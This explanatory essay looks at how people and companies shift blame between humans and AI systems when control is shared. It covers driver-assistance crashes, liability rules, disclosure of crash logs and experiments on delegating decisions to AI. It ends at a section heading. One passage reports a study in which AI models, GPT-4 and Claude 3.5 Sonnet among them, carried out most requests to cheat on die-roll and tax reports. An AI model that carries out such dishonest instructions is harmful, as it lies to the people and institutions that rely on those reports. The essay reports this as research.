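# Strategic blame-shifting between humans and AI systems when responsibility is ambiguous

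## Who can blame whom when a person and an AI system share control

Strategic blame-shifting means blaming another party for a harm to avoid bad consequences for oneself, without believing that the other party deserves the blame. Shared control between people and AI systems creates many opportunities for it. When a driver and software both steer a car, outsiders often cannot tell which of them caused the damage, and everyone involved could lose money or reputation depending on the answer.

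In a hypothetical crash, a man rents a car whose software can steer, brake and keep its distance from the car ahead. On a dim residential street, the car hits a cyclist, causing her $100,000 in losses. The driver tells the police that the car was driving itself. The carmaker replies that the driver overrode the software by pressing the accelerator. The rental company says that the cyclist had no lights and rode out in front of the car.

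The driver here is the operator, the person using or supervising the system when the harm occurs. The carmaker, which built the system, is the developer. The rental company, which put it into service, is the deployer, and the cyclist is the victim. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a carmaker sells its own driving software directly to the public. With chatbots, the developer and deployer are often different companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of Microsoft deploying a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They point out that two such companies can agree by contract how to share liability. A driver renting a car has little chance to negotiate those terms, and the cyclist has no contract with any of the other parties.

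A similar real crash happened in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on where the road ended, at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, and hit a house, killing an occupant, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Tesla said he had overridden it. The victim's family sued both, and ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) describes the suit as claiming that Tesla was "at least partially responsible".

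### Why it is hard to say who was in control

Most disputes of this kind involve Level 2 driver assistance. The level comes from a scale of driving automation, running from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed, but the human stays "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. According to SAE's own chart, in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving even with both feet off the pedals and no hand on the wheel, and must supervise constantly.

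The NTSB notes that Tesla classes its Full Self Driving (Supervised) as a Level 2 system. That label assigns responsibility to the human before anything has gone wrong. But it only describes how the work of driving is split, so a court can still find that the developer designed the system badly.

The split also leaves the human to watch while the software does most of the visible work, and people are bad at watching. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that drivers find it harder to stay focused as the automation becomes more reliable. A newsletter article, *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, adds that drivers who overrate the system fail to see why they must keep supervising it. Such a driver can sincerely say "the car was driving" even though he was still the driver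 on SAE's scale.

Handovers make responsibility unclear in a different way. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over on request. If the car crashes two seconds after the request, the driver can say he had not yet taken control, and the developer can say the system had already given it up.

An override is a human input, such as pressing the accelerator, that takes precedence over the automated system but doesn't necessarily switch it off. According to the NTSB, the driver in the Katy crash had the self-driving system engaged at the time and had overridden it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. So "the car was in self-driving mode" and "the driver overrode it" can both accurately describe the same few seconds, and much of the argument after a crash like this is about which description people hear first.

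Someone with a complete log of what an AI system did may still be unable to explain why the system did it. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the American Law Institute, reports that because of this opacity, many legal scholars think it will usually be infeasible to prove carelessness or a defect.

Records should at least settle who did what. Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, pedal and brake data for the seconds around a crash, typically when the impact is severe enough to set off the airbags. In *Event Data Recorders* (2024), NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have an EDR that meets its standard. Manufacturers must also make a download tool commercially available, so others can read the data too.

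A car's event data recorder stores little data, though. The current standard requires five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. According to the NHTSA rule, when researchers checked recorders against real crashes in which cars left the road, the five-second window missed the start of the driver's steering in 88% of them. NHTSA has ordered a longer record of 20 seconds at ten samples a second, but its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delays the change. The phase-in now starts in September 2028 and covers all the vehicles most manufacturers make three years later.

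Even a longer record might not show whether driver assistance was on, because neither rule requires the recorder to store that. Some manufacturers do so voluntarily. The standard also lets them record either the accelerator pedal or the engine throttle, and the two do not always match in a modern car, where electronics link them. A throttle reading alone cannot show whether the driver or the software set the speed.

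The developer usually holds the fuller records. According to Pearl (2026), in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*, Tesla could view the crash data very quickly after the Katy crash. Within days, its head of AI was saying publicly that the driver had floored the pedal. Investigators also downloaded the crash data, and by 3 July court records also described the pedal as all the way down, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). The data the NTSB published on 15 July matched Tesla's account of the pedal. But Tesla was a defendant, and it could read the data within days and decide for itself what to make public.

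### Causing, blaming, finding fault and paying

People misunderstand each other when they argue about such accidents because "responsible" can mean several different things. Suppose that in the invented crash the software detected the cyclist late and the driver was looking at his phone. Both caused the collision, in the sense that it would not have happened if the software had detected the cyclist sooner or if the driver had been watching the road. A machine can cause an event in this sense just as a person can.

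Moral blame is a reaction to harm, and people direct it at machines as well as at other people. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants and found that they blamed AI systems, developers and users by different standards. When an AI decision seemed unfair or harmful, participants put more blame on the humans but hardly any more on the machine. Whether participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Lima and colleagues distinguish this reaction from the question of who must answer for the harm, but they see a link between the two, since an AI system that absorbs blame could shield the people behind it.

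Legal fault is a finding that a person or company fell short of a legal standard. It does not always determine who pays. A driver at fault may have an insurer who pays for him, or he may have no money and pay nothing. A company can owe compensation for a defective product even if no one has proved that it was careless.

An AI system can cause harm and attract blame, but under current law it is not a legal person. As Nguyen and colleagues put it, it cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim. "The AI did it" may therefore correctly describe the cause, but a person or company still has to take on the AI's share of the liability. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when blame first given to the AI moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

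### Who pays on a $100,000 loss

Tort law governs when a party at fault must pay compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes it as the rules for remedying harms caused by wrongful or injurious actions. The details differ between US states, and some legislatures are now rewriting them to address AI.

Negligence is a failure to use reasonable care that injures someone or damages property. The injured person must prove it by the greater weight of the evidence, according to Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts*. AI developers owe this duty of care to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, according to Lawfare, so the cyclist needs no contract with the carmaker. Product liability generally requires proof that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless, according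 to Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*. An override helps the carmaker against either claim because it suggests that a foot on the pedal, not the software, caused the crash.

If the jury in the invented case finds the driver 60% at fault, the carmaker 30%, the cyclist 10% and the rental company 0%, the cyclist is entitled to $90,000, because comparative fault reduces a victim's compensation by her own share of the blame. If one defendant can't pay its share, the amount she collects depends on the liability rule. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, while under joint and several liability she can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, though never more than her total loss, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains. In the last three rows below, the driver can pay only $20,000.

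| Rule | Driver pays | Carmaker pays | Cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only, everyone can pay | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Several-only, driver short of money | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, driver short of money | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row shows an older, harsher rule, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Many states use a compromise that bars recovery only when the victim bears about half the fault or more.

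An argument between two defendants about who was in control can cost a third person money. In the second row, each percentage point of fault that the carmaker shifts to the driver saves the carmaker $1,000. The driver cannot pay more than he already does, so the cyclist receives $1,000 less.

### Which way the blame moves

The operator can blame the machine. A driver, for example, may do so to avoid a criminal charge, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, and his account may go unchallenged unless someone reads the machine's records.

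The developer or the deployer can blame the user. Level 2 driving automation makes this easy, since the human was officially driving throughout. The accusation may well be correct, but it can also blame someone who had very little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for that position.

The victim can also end up bearing the loss. Sometimes a defendant aims for that, as the rental company does with its story about the missing lights, but it can happen without anyone lying. The cyclist has to prove her case, and if the evidence makes it equally likely that the driver or the software was at fault, her claim may fail against both. Suing everyone at once, as the family in Katy did, is reasonable for people who were not in the car and have none of the data.

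### Telling a lie from an honest mistake

An operator who wrongly says that the machine was in control may believe it. Honest misattribution, a sincere but wrong belief about who or what caused the harm, is common when control is shared. A driver who stamps on the accelerator thinking it is the brake will feel the car surge and honestly report that it accelerated on its own. NHTSA calls this pedal misapplication and expects the faster sampling in its 2024 rule to help investigators spot it.

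To show that someone shifted blame strategically, an investigator therefore needs evidence of what that person knew or believed when they spoke. A false account does not prove a lie, and neither does a motive, because everyone in these disputes has one.

The Katy case shows how hard that is to get. The court records that ABC7 Chicago summarises contain far more than most crash files. The driver allegedly told investigators that he last remembered being on a highway in full self-driving mode, and that he "passed out". The car's data show that the accelerator was fully pressed and the brake was not used, and investigators found no mechanical fault. Tests for a seizure, a stroke, a heart attack, alcohol and street drugs came back negative. His phone held searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

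The pedal data are strong evidence against the idea that the software drove the car into the house by itself. They show much less about the driver's honesty, since a man who had lost consciousness would not know what his foot had done. The medical tests make some innocent explanations less likely but do not rule out all of them, since a blood sample would not show whether he had nodded off. The searches suggest why he might have pressed the pedal but show little about what he believed afterwards. These are all allegations. He had entered no plea when ABC News reported on 16 July, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

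A company that blames the user has usually had the chance to read the log first, so ignorance is a weaker excuse, but its engineers can still misread an entry or assume that "override" proves more than it does. Emails from the days before the public statement would help an investigator tell an honest mistake from deliberate blame-shifting, as would comparing the seconds of data the company released with those it withheld.

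## When a false account pays: a worked model

Investigators can work out whether a driver stood to gain by falsely blaming the car, though they can rarely prove what he believed at the time. This model uses five quantities to do that. It is an invented illustration, not a published result, and it uses round dollar figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The choice facing a driver at fault

In this model, the driver who hit the cyclist was at fault and knows it. If he admits it, he pays F. If the court believes the machine was to blame, he pays a smaller amount, f, which is more than zero because he still had a duty to supervise.

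With probability q, someone checks his account against reliable evidence, such as the car's log. This is the verification probability. A check always exposes a lie in this model, and the driver then pays F plus a penalty S. If nobody checks, the court believes him with probability a. If it doesn't believe him, he pays F, as he would have done anyway. So on average a lie costs him:

q(F + S) + (1 − q)(af + (1 − a)F)

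Honesty costs F. Lying is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − q) × a × (F − f) > q × S

The left side is what a successful lie saves, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The right side is the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check. Solving for q gives the threshold below which lying pays:

q* = a(F − f) / (a(F − f) + S)

Let F be $100,000, f be $20,000 and a be 0.5, so that an unchecked lie saves the driver $40,000 on average. With a penalty of $40,000, the threshold is 40,000 / 80,000, or 0.5, so lying pays unless someone checks at least half of such accounts. With a penalty of $160,000, the threshold drops to 0.2. The table compares the average cost of lying with the $100,000 cost of honesty.

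| Chance of a check | Penalty of $40,000 | Penalty of $160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $68,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $76,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | $84,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $160,000 |

With no penalty, the threshold is 1. A liar who is caught owes only what he already owed, so he loses nothing by trying.

A large penalty may deter very little because S applies only to a proven lie, and the log can show that an account was false without showing that the driver knew it. If a court can prove knowledge in only one in four exposed cases, a $160,000 penalty costs an exposed liar $40,000 on average, and the threshold goes back up to 0.5. The court could avoid this problem by penalising every false account, but it would then punish drivers who sincerely mistook the accelerator for the brake. The penalty wouldn't deter those drivers, since they believe their accounts are true.

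The model leaves out a good deal about real drivers and real checks. Some people won't lie even when it pays. Others would be so frightened by a small chance of owing $260,000 that the average cost would matter little to them. A driver with only $20,000 in assets pays $20,000 whatever he says, so neither F nor a fine affects him, although a criminal charge might. A driver whose insurer pays the victim cares mostly about his premium and his licence. The model also treats q as fixed, but checks cost money and insurers choose which claims to examine. Real checks also sometimes go wrong, so a faulty log could make a truthful driver look like a liar.

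### How false claims hurt people with true ones

So far, the chance that the court believes an unchecked claim has been fixed, but a sensible court would consider how many claims of this kind are true.

Imagine 1,000 crashes, of which the machine caused 100 and the operators caused 900. All 100 operators whose machine failed say so. If half of the other 900 also blame the machine, only 100 of the 550 claims against it are true, or about 18%. If nobody had lied, every claim would have been true. The percentage is the same if some of the 450 operators who wrongly blame the machine are sincerely mistaken.

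An 18% chance of being true is too low to win a civil case that requires the greater weight of the evidence. A court with no other evidence would reject all 550 claims, including the 100 true ones. But if courts rejected every unchecked claim, operators would gain nothing by lying and would stop, which would make the claims credible again.

The model settles between these extremes. When 100 of the 900 operators at fault lie (about 11%), a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the court could reasonably accept or reject an unchecked one. The number of liars stays at that level only if the court believes just enough claims to make lying and honesty equally expensive. With a $40,000 penalty and checks on one claim in five, it believes one unchecked claim in eight.

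This is a bad result for an operator whose machine really did fail. A check clears him 20% of the time, but otherwise he has only a one in eight chance that the court believes him. He pays $76,000 on average, when he should pay $20,000. If someone checks half of all claims instead, the court can afford to believe half of the unchecked ones, and his average payment falls to $40,000. The operators at fault pay $100,000 on average in both cases, so all the benefit of the extra checking goes to the people telling the truth. (Part of it comes from the checks themselves and part from the court's greater trust in the claims that nobody checked.)

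### A company that stays silent about its log

A carmaker that holds the log often doesn't need to lie. It can publish a log that clears it and say nothing about one that doesn't. Silence is not a false statement, so the penalty S does not apply.

In 1981, two economists argued that this kind of silence should fail. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) described a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

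In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". He suggested that such models could also describe courtroom battles.

Suppose a crash log can show that the software was 0%, 30%, 60% or 100% to blame. Carmakers with a 0% log publish it. The court then assumes that a silent carmaker's software was at least 30% to blame, so carmakers with a 30% log publish too, because the court would otherwise assume something worse. The same reasoning then applies at 60%. Only carmakers with a 100% log stay silent, so the court knows what their logs show. Economists call this unravelling. Tesla's quick public statement about the pedal data in the Katy crash fits the theory, since those data favoured the company,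 but one favourable disclosure doesn't show what a company does with unfavourable data.

Unravelling works only if the court knows that a log exists. Milgrom noted that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the harder case, where the buyer cannot, to others. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. Dye's answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

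A carmaker can do the same if logs sometimes go unrecorded or get lost. Suppose the software was at fault in 50 of 100 crashes, and carmakers publish every log that clears them. If a log exists 80% of the time, they publish 40. The software was at fault in 50 of the 60 crashes without a published log, or 83%. If a log exists only 40% of the time, they publish 20, and the software was at fault in 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the 10% base rate used earlier for machine-caused crashes.

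| How often a log exists | Software at fault, given silence (50% base rate) | Software at fault, given silence (10% base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 83% | 36% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 16% |

At the lower base rate, the possibility that logs are missing protects a silent carmaker well. A court that needs to be more than 50% sure could hold the carmaker's silence against it only if logs existed in more than about 89% of crashes. Event data recorders are common, but they don't necessarily show who was in control, so their presence doesn't guarantee that such logs exist.

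According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in models of this kind when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that she has none. A carmaker with no log would therefore gain from being able to prove it, for instance by showing that this car model never recorded who was in control. The court could then treat its case separately and be more suspicious of the companies that stayed silent without such proof.

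Outsiders may also discover later that a silent company withheld evidence. Jung and Kwon point out that they can sometimes tell because managers respond to independent bad news by releasing data that make it look less bad. In a crash case, an investigator might recover a damaging reading from the car, and the carmaker might then produce a fuller log that softens it. The court would then know that the company had the log all along. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), where the facts change over time, a sender with bad, timestamped evidence does best to disclose it only after a delay. If companies treat crash logs the same way, a slow release is a reason for suspicion.

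Theoretical models differ on whether making companies pay for hiding evidence leads them to disclose more. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) reports Dye's 2017 result that higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. The paper's own model predicts that higher damages can make a firm switch to full disclosure earlier. Both results concern the sale of assets to investors, who price in any damages they expect to receive, so neither applies directly to a court deciding who caused a crash.

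All of this assumes that the court considers what a carmaker's silence implies. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists naive receivers and the cost of disclosure among the known obstacles to unravelling. If jurors don't notice that a log is missing, a carmaker can withhold a bad one even when every car keeps perfect records.

### What successful blame-shifting does to care

False accounts change who pays after a crash and also make crashes more likely. Suppose a driver can spend $3,000 on a precaution that cuts his crash risk from 10% to 5%. If a crash costs him $100,000, the precaution saves him $5,000 on average, so he should buy it.

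If lying works 60% of the time and carries no penalty when it fails, the driver's average cost per crash falls to $52,000, because he pays $20,000 six times in ten and $100,000 the other four. The precaution now saves him only $2,600, less than its $3,000 price, so he doesn't buy it. The cyclist's injuries are as bad as before, so society loses $5,000 worth of safety to save $3,000. With these numbers, the driver stops buying the precaution once lying works more than half the time. Checks and penalties can reverse this. At the threshold q*, lying costs him as much as honesty, so he faces the full $100,000 again and has reason to buy the precaution.

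A developer that can push its losses onto users has the same reason to spend too little on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human approves the last step taken by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The human is exposed to liability, but the designer of the retrieval or memory software that caused the error is not.

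Shared control can weaken the incentive for care even if everyone is honest. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members work towards a joint result. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof for a team that can see its total output but not each member's effort. If output drops, nobody knows who slacked off, so to deter slacking the team would have to cut each member's pay by more than that member would gain from it. Together, those cuts exceed the output lost when one member slacks. A team that shares out exactly what it earns cannot make them, so no such sharing rule can get everyone to work as hard as they should.

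A crash under shared control has much the same structure when nobody can tell who was careless. If the driver and the carmaker split each $100,000 loss equally, the driver's $3,000 precaution saves him only $2,500, so even an honest driver skips it. The carmaker skips an equally good precaution for the same reason. A reliable control record, meaning a log showing whether the human or the system was acting at a given moment, helps with this problem as well as with lying, because it can help the court charge the whole loss to whoever was careless.

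Holmström's solution was to stop balancing the budget. In the crash case, the driver and the carmaker would each pay the full $100,000, with the extra $100,000 going to someone outside the dispute. Each precaution would then save its buyer $5,000. Blaming the other party would also become pointless, because F and f would be equal and q* would be zero. But the scheme charges careful people for other people's carelessness, and Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it does not generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk.

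Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, makes a comparable proposal for a future in which nobody drives, with strict liability and damages paid to the state. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that victims who receive nothing have no incentive to sue. That would matter for false accounts too, since a lawsuit often prompts somebody to examine the log.

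*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models the division of liability as a way to influence frontline staff in a service with limited capacity. Liability can encourage more care, but a clinician who spends longer checking the AI's advice may protect one patient while others wait.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models liability between human drivers and automated cars as a game with decisions at three levels. A lawmaker decides how strictly to judge human drivers compared with automated cars. A manufacturer then chooses how good the cars' sensors will be, and human drivers choose how careful to be when they encounter an automated car. When two vehicles crash, each side's share of the loss depends on its level of care relative to its standard. If the standards are equal and the automated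 car's level of care was twice the human driver's, the driver bears two thirds of the loss.

In the main simulation, the manufacturer improved its sensors as automated cars spread, up to a market share of about 70%. Human drivers responded by taking less care around automated cars, and they were also less careful around them than around other human drivers. The total crash rate still fell as automated cars spread, so the drivers' carelessness offset only part of the safety gain.

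The model divides losses according to how careful each side actually was, so neither side can lie about it. If the driver in the two-thirds example could convince the court that he had been twice as careful as he was, his share of a $100,000 loss would fall from about $67,000 to $50,000. Di and colleagues also limited their model to fully automated cars, leaving out Levels 2 and 3 because modelling those would require a deeper understanding of how people interact with the machine.

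Guerra and colleagues include a human operator who shares control with a machine. They propose that operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and that the manufacturer pays when neither was negligent. In their basic model, which assumes the court can tell who was negligent, this rule gives operators and victims the right incentive to take care and the manufacturer the right incentive to invest in safer robots. They also examine how the rule affects the parties' incentives to gather evidence.

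Their rule raises the value of a false account. If the cyclist was careful, a negligent operator pays the whole $100,000 and a careful one pays nothing, so f falls from $20,000 to zero. With a $40,000 penalty and a court that believes half of unchecked claims, the threshold rises from 50% to about 56%. The manufacturer has an equal financial stake in the same finding, and it usually holds the log.

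## Handing a decision to AI to escape responsibility

A manager who expects anger over a decision can try to avoid blame by letting someone or something else make it. If a company's AI system picks the employees to lay off, the manager can truthfully say that the AI chose them, and the system's log will show this. That is safer than lying, as a driver might after a crash, because someone could check the log and expose the lie. Since the manager doesn't have to lie, checks and penalties for lying do nothing to deter this kind of blame-shifting.

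It is hard to show that anyone delegates to AI to escape responsibility, because people also do it when AI is quicker, cheaper or better at the task, and a manager may have several motives at once. Researchers therefore use laboratory games, in which they can control the delegate's skill and what the decision-maker stands to gain.

### Delegating to other people

Economists first studied the question with human delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four with 20 points to share. One player, the dictator, could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

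When a dictator delegated the decision and the second player chose the unfair split, the losers punished mainly the second player and punished the dictator very little. Dictators delegated three times as often when the losers could punish as when they couldn't, which is strong evidence that they were trying to avoid punishment. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) studied people who could either decide how much to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

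Bartling and Fischbacher also had some dictators delegate to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. This shifted some of the punishment too, but less than delegating to a person did. It isn't clear which an AI system would resemble. It seems to make choices, as a person does, but like a die, it can't be punished by losing points.

### Whether a machine delegate softens the response

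In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles and got about four wrong on average. Participants then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person in the room for 76 participants, and an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room for the other 73. The other participant got the bonus only if the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was right.

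The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. This person chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one had happened. The table shows the average amounts. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if delegating had no effect.

| Delegate and outcome | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating | p-value |
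|---|---|---|---|
| Person, wrong answer | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Algorithm, wrong answer | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |
| Person, right answer | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.720 |
| Algorithm, right answer | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.106 |

All the averages are positive, so what Feier and colleagues describe as lighter punishment was a larger reward. After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.43 units (44 cents) more than people who had relied on their own work, while people who had delegated to a person got only about one unit more. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

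Feier and colleagues' data support this only weakly. They tested for a gain within each group but do not report testing whether the gain was larger with the algorithm than with a person. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. Delegating to the algorithm also brought 3.22 units more after a right answer, which is not much less than 4.43, so the people affected may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome. Feier and colleagues say that others need to replicate the result in different settings.

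Participants did not seem to anticipate the lighter treatment. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The best predictor of delegation was how many mistakes people thought they had made. They seem to have delegated mainly because they expected the delegate to do better, which is a good reason to delegate. Even if delegating to the algorithm did reduce their blame, there is little sign that they did it for that reason, so this was not strategic blame-shifting.

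### Why people might prefer an AI delegate

Some people may want to escape their own sense of responsibility even when nobody can punish them. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two online experiments with 5,639 participants, many of whom faced a real decision about a donation. By default, $5 would go to a charity to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to buy vitamin A for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn which charity got the money. Some could delegate only to another participant and others only to an AI. The choice did not affect their own pay, and the researchers made the donation for one participant in ten.

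In the first study, whose participants were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% and 18.3%. This is striking because people usually tell researchers that they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech also told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

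In the second study, some participants only imagined the decision. A real donation made people more willing to delegate to the AI (29.7%, against 25.9% for an imagined one) and less willing to delegate to a person (15.9% against 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech had predicted only the first change. They suggest that passing a hard choice to another ordinary person looks like evasion, whereas passing it to an AI can look like using a better method.

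Hüholt and Szech infer from an experiment that people raise their opinion of AI when they need an excuse to let it make a moral decision. Participants rated how well an AI could make moral decisions like the one in the experiment. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person gave it 2.47 in both cases. The experiment assigned participants to groups at random, so people who already admired AI should have been spread evenly among them. The shift is small, however, and a real decision may also have made people think harder about what an AI could do.

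The reasons people gave in the first study allow a more innocent explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Far more people delegated to the AI, so the number who wanted to hand over responsibility was about a dozen in each group. Most of the extra delegation to AI therefore came from people who said it would choose better, and some of them may have believed this before they delegated.

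Someone who has talked himself into trusting an AI because it suits him is telling the truth when he later says he thought it would decide better, but his belief was not an ordinary mistake. An investigator who searches his emails for signs that he knew otherwise may find none, because he had already convinced himself by the time he wrote them.

Similar beliefs can appear after a harm. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2024) asked 391 Americans to imagine that a self-driving Tesla, set to its "Assertive" profile, had hit a pedestrian. Half imagined that they owned the car, and half that someone called Alex did. The imagined owners judged themselves less harshly than the other group judged Alex (−32.6 against −36.0, on a scale from −50 to 50 where lower is harsher). They also credited the car with more awareness and agency (3.9 out of 7, against 3.5). Dong and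 Bocian treat this second rating as a proxy for how responsible people think the car is. That is questionable, because someone can believe that a car senses its surroundings without holding it responsible for anything.

Their second study used Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. Participants imagined that they or another person had asked Delphi about keeping $8 of a $10 sum and giving a partner $2, and had then split the money that way. If Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves less harshly than the other person (−11.6 against −20.8). If Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9). Participants therefore seemed to use the AI's advice as an excuse only when it supported what they did. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people will find it hard to shift blame to an AI adviser that objected on the record.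 But these participants had only imagined doing wrong, and people who have actually hurt someone may judge themselves differently.

### Giving the machine a vague instruction

People can also decide to cheat and leave the details to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and were paid for the number reported for each, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the numbers themselves. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

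| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine chose how to get there, which is harder for someone who has spelled out the lie by writing "if the roll is 1, report 6". Köbis and colleagues think this deniability explains the pattern. Part of the drop in honesty could come from how they counted, since they classed every dial setting except full accuracy as at least partial cheating. However, they found the same pattern when they measured the size of the false reports and when they reworded the dial's labels.

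In a second version, participants could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated regardless of how they had to instruct the machine. As in the puzzle experiment, people do not seem to have chosen the machine to escape responsibility. Those who delegated cheated at about the same rates as in the first version.

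When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for much the same thing whether the delegate was a machine or a person. In the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people. In a tax game, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%.

The delegates differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current systems. If they do, someone who wants a delegate to cheat has less reason to fear a refusal from an AI than from a person. The typed request could still incriminate them later, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines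 may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, the AI did little more than carry out the decision. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, yet about 35% chose to do so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. People with generous preferences used ChatGPT more than selfish people did. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more guilt to shift onto the AI. To separate the effect of the AI's seeming responsibility from the effect of the procedure, they included a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps.

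### Experiments that found no advantage for machines

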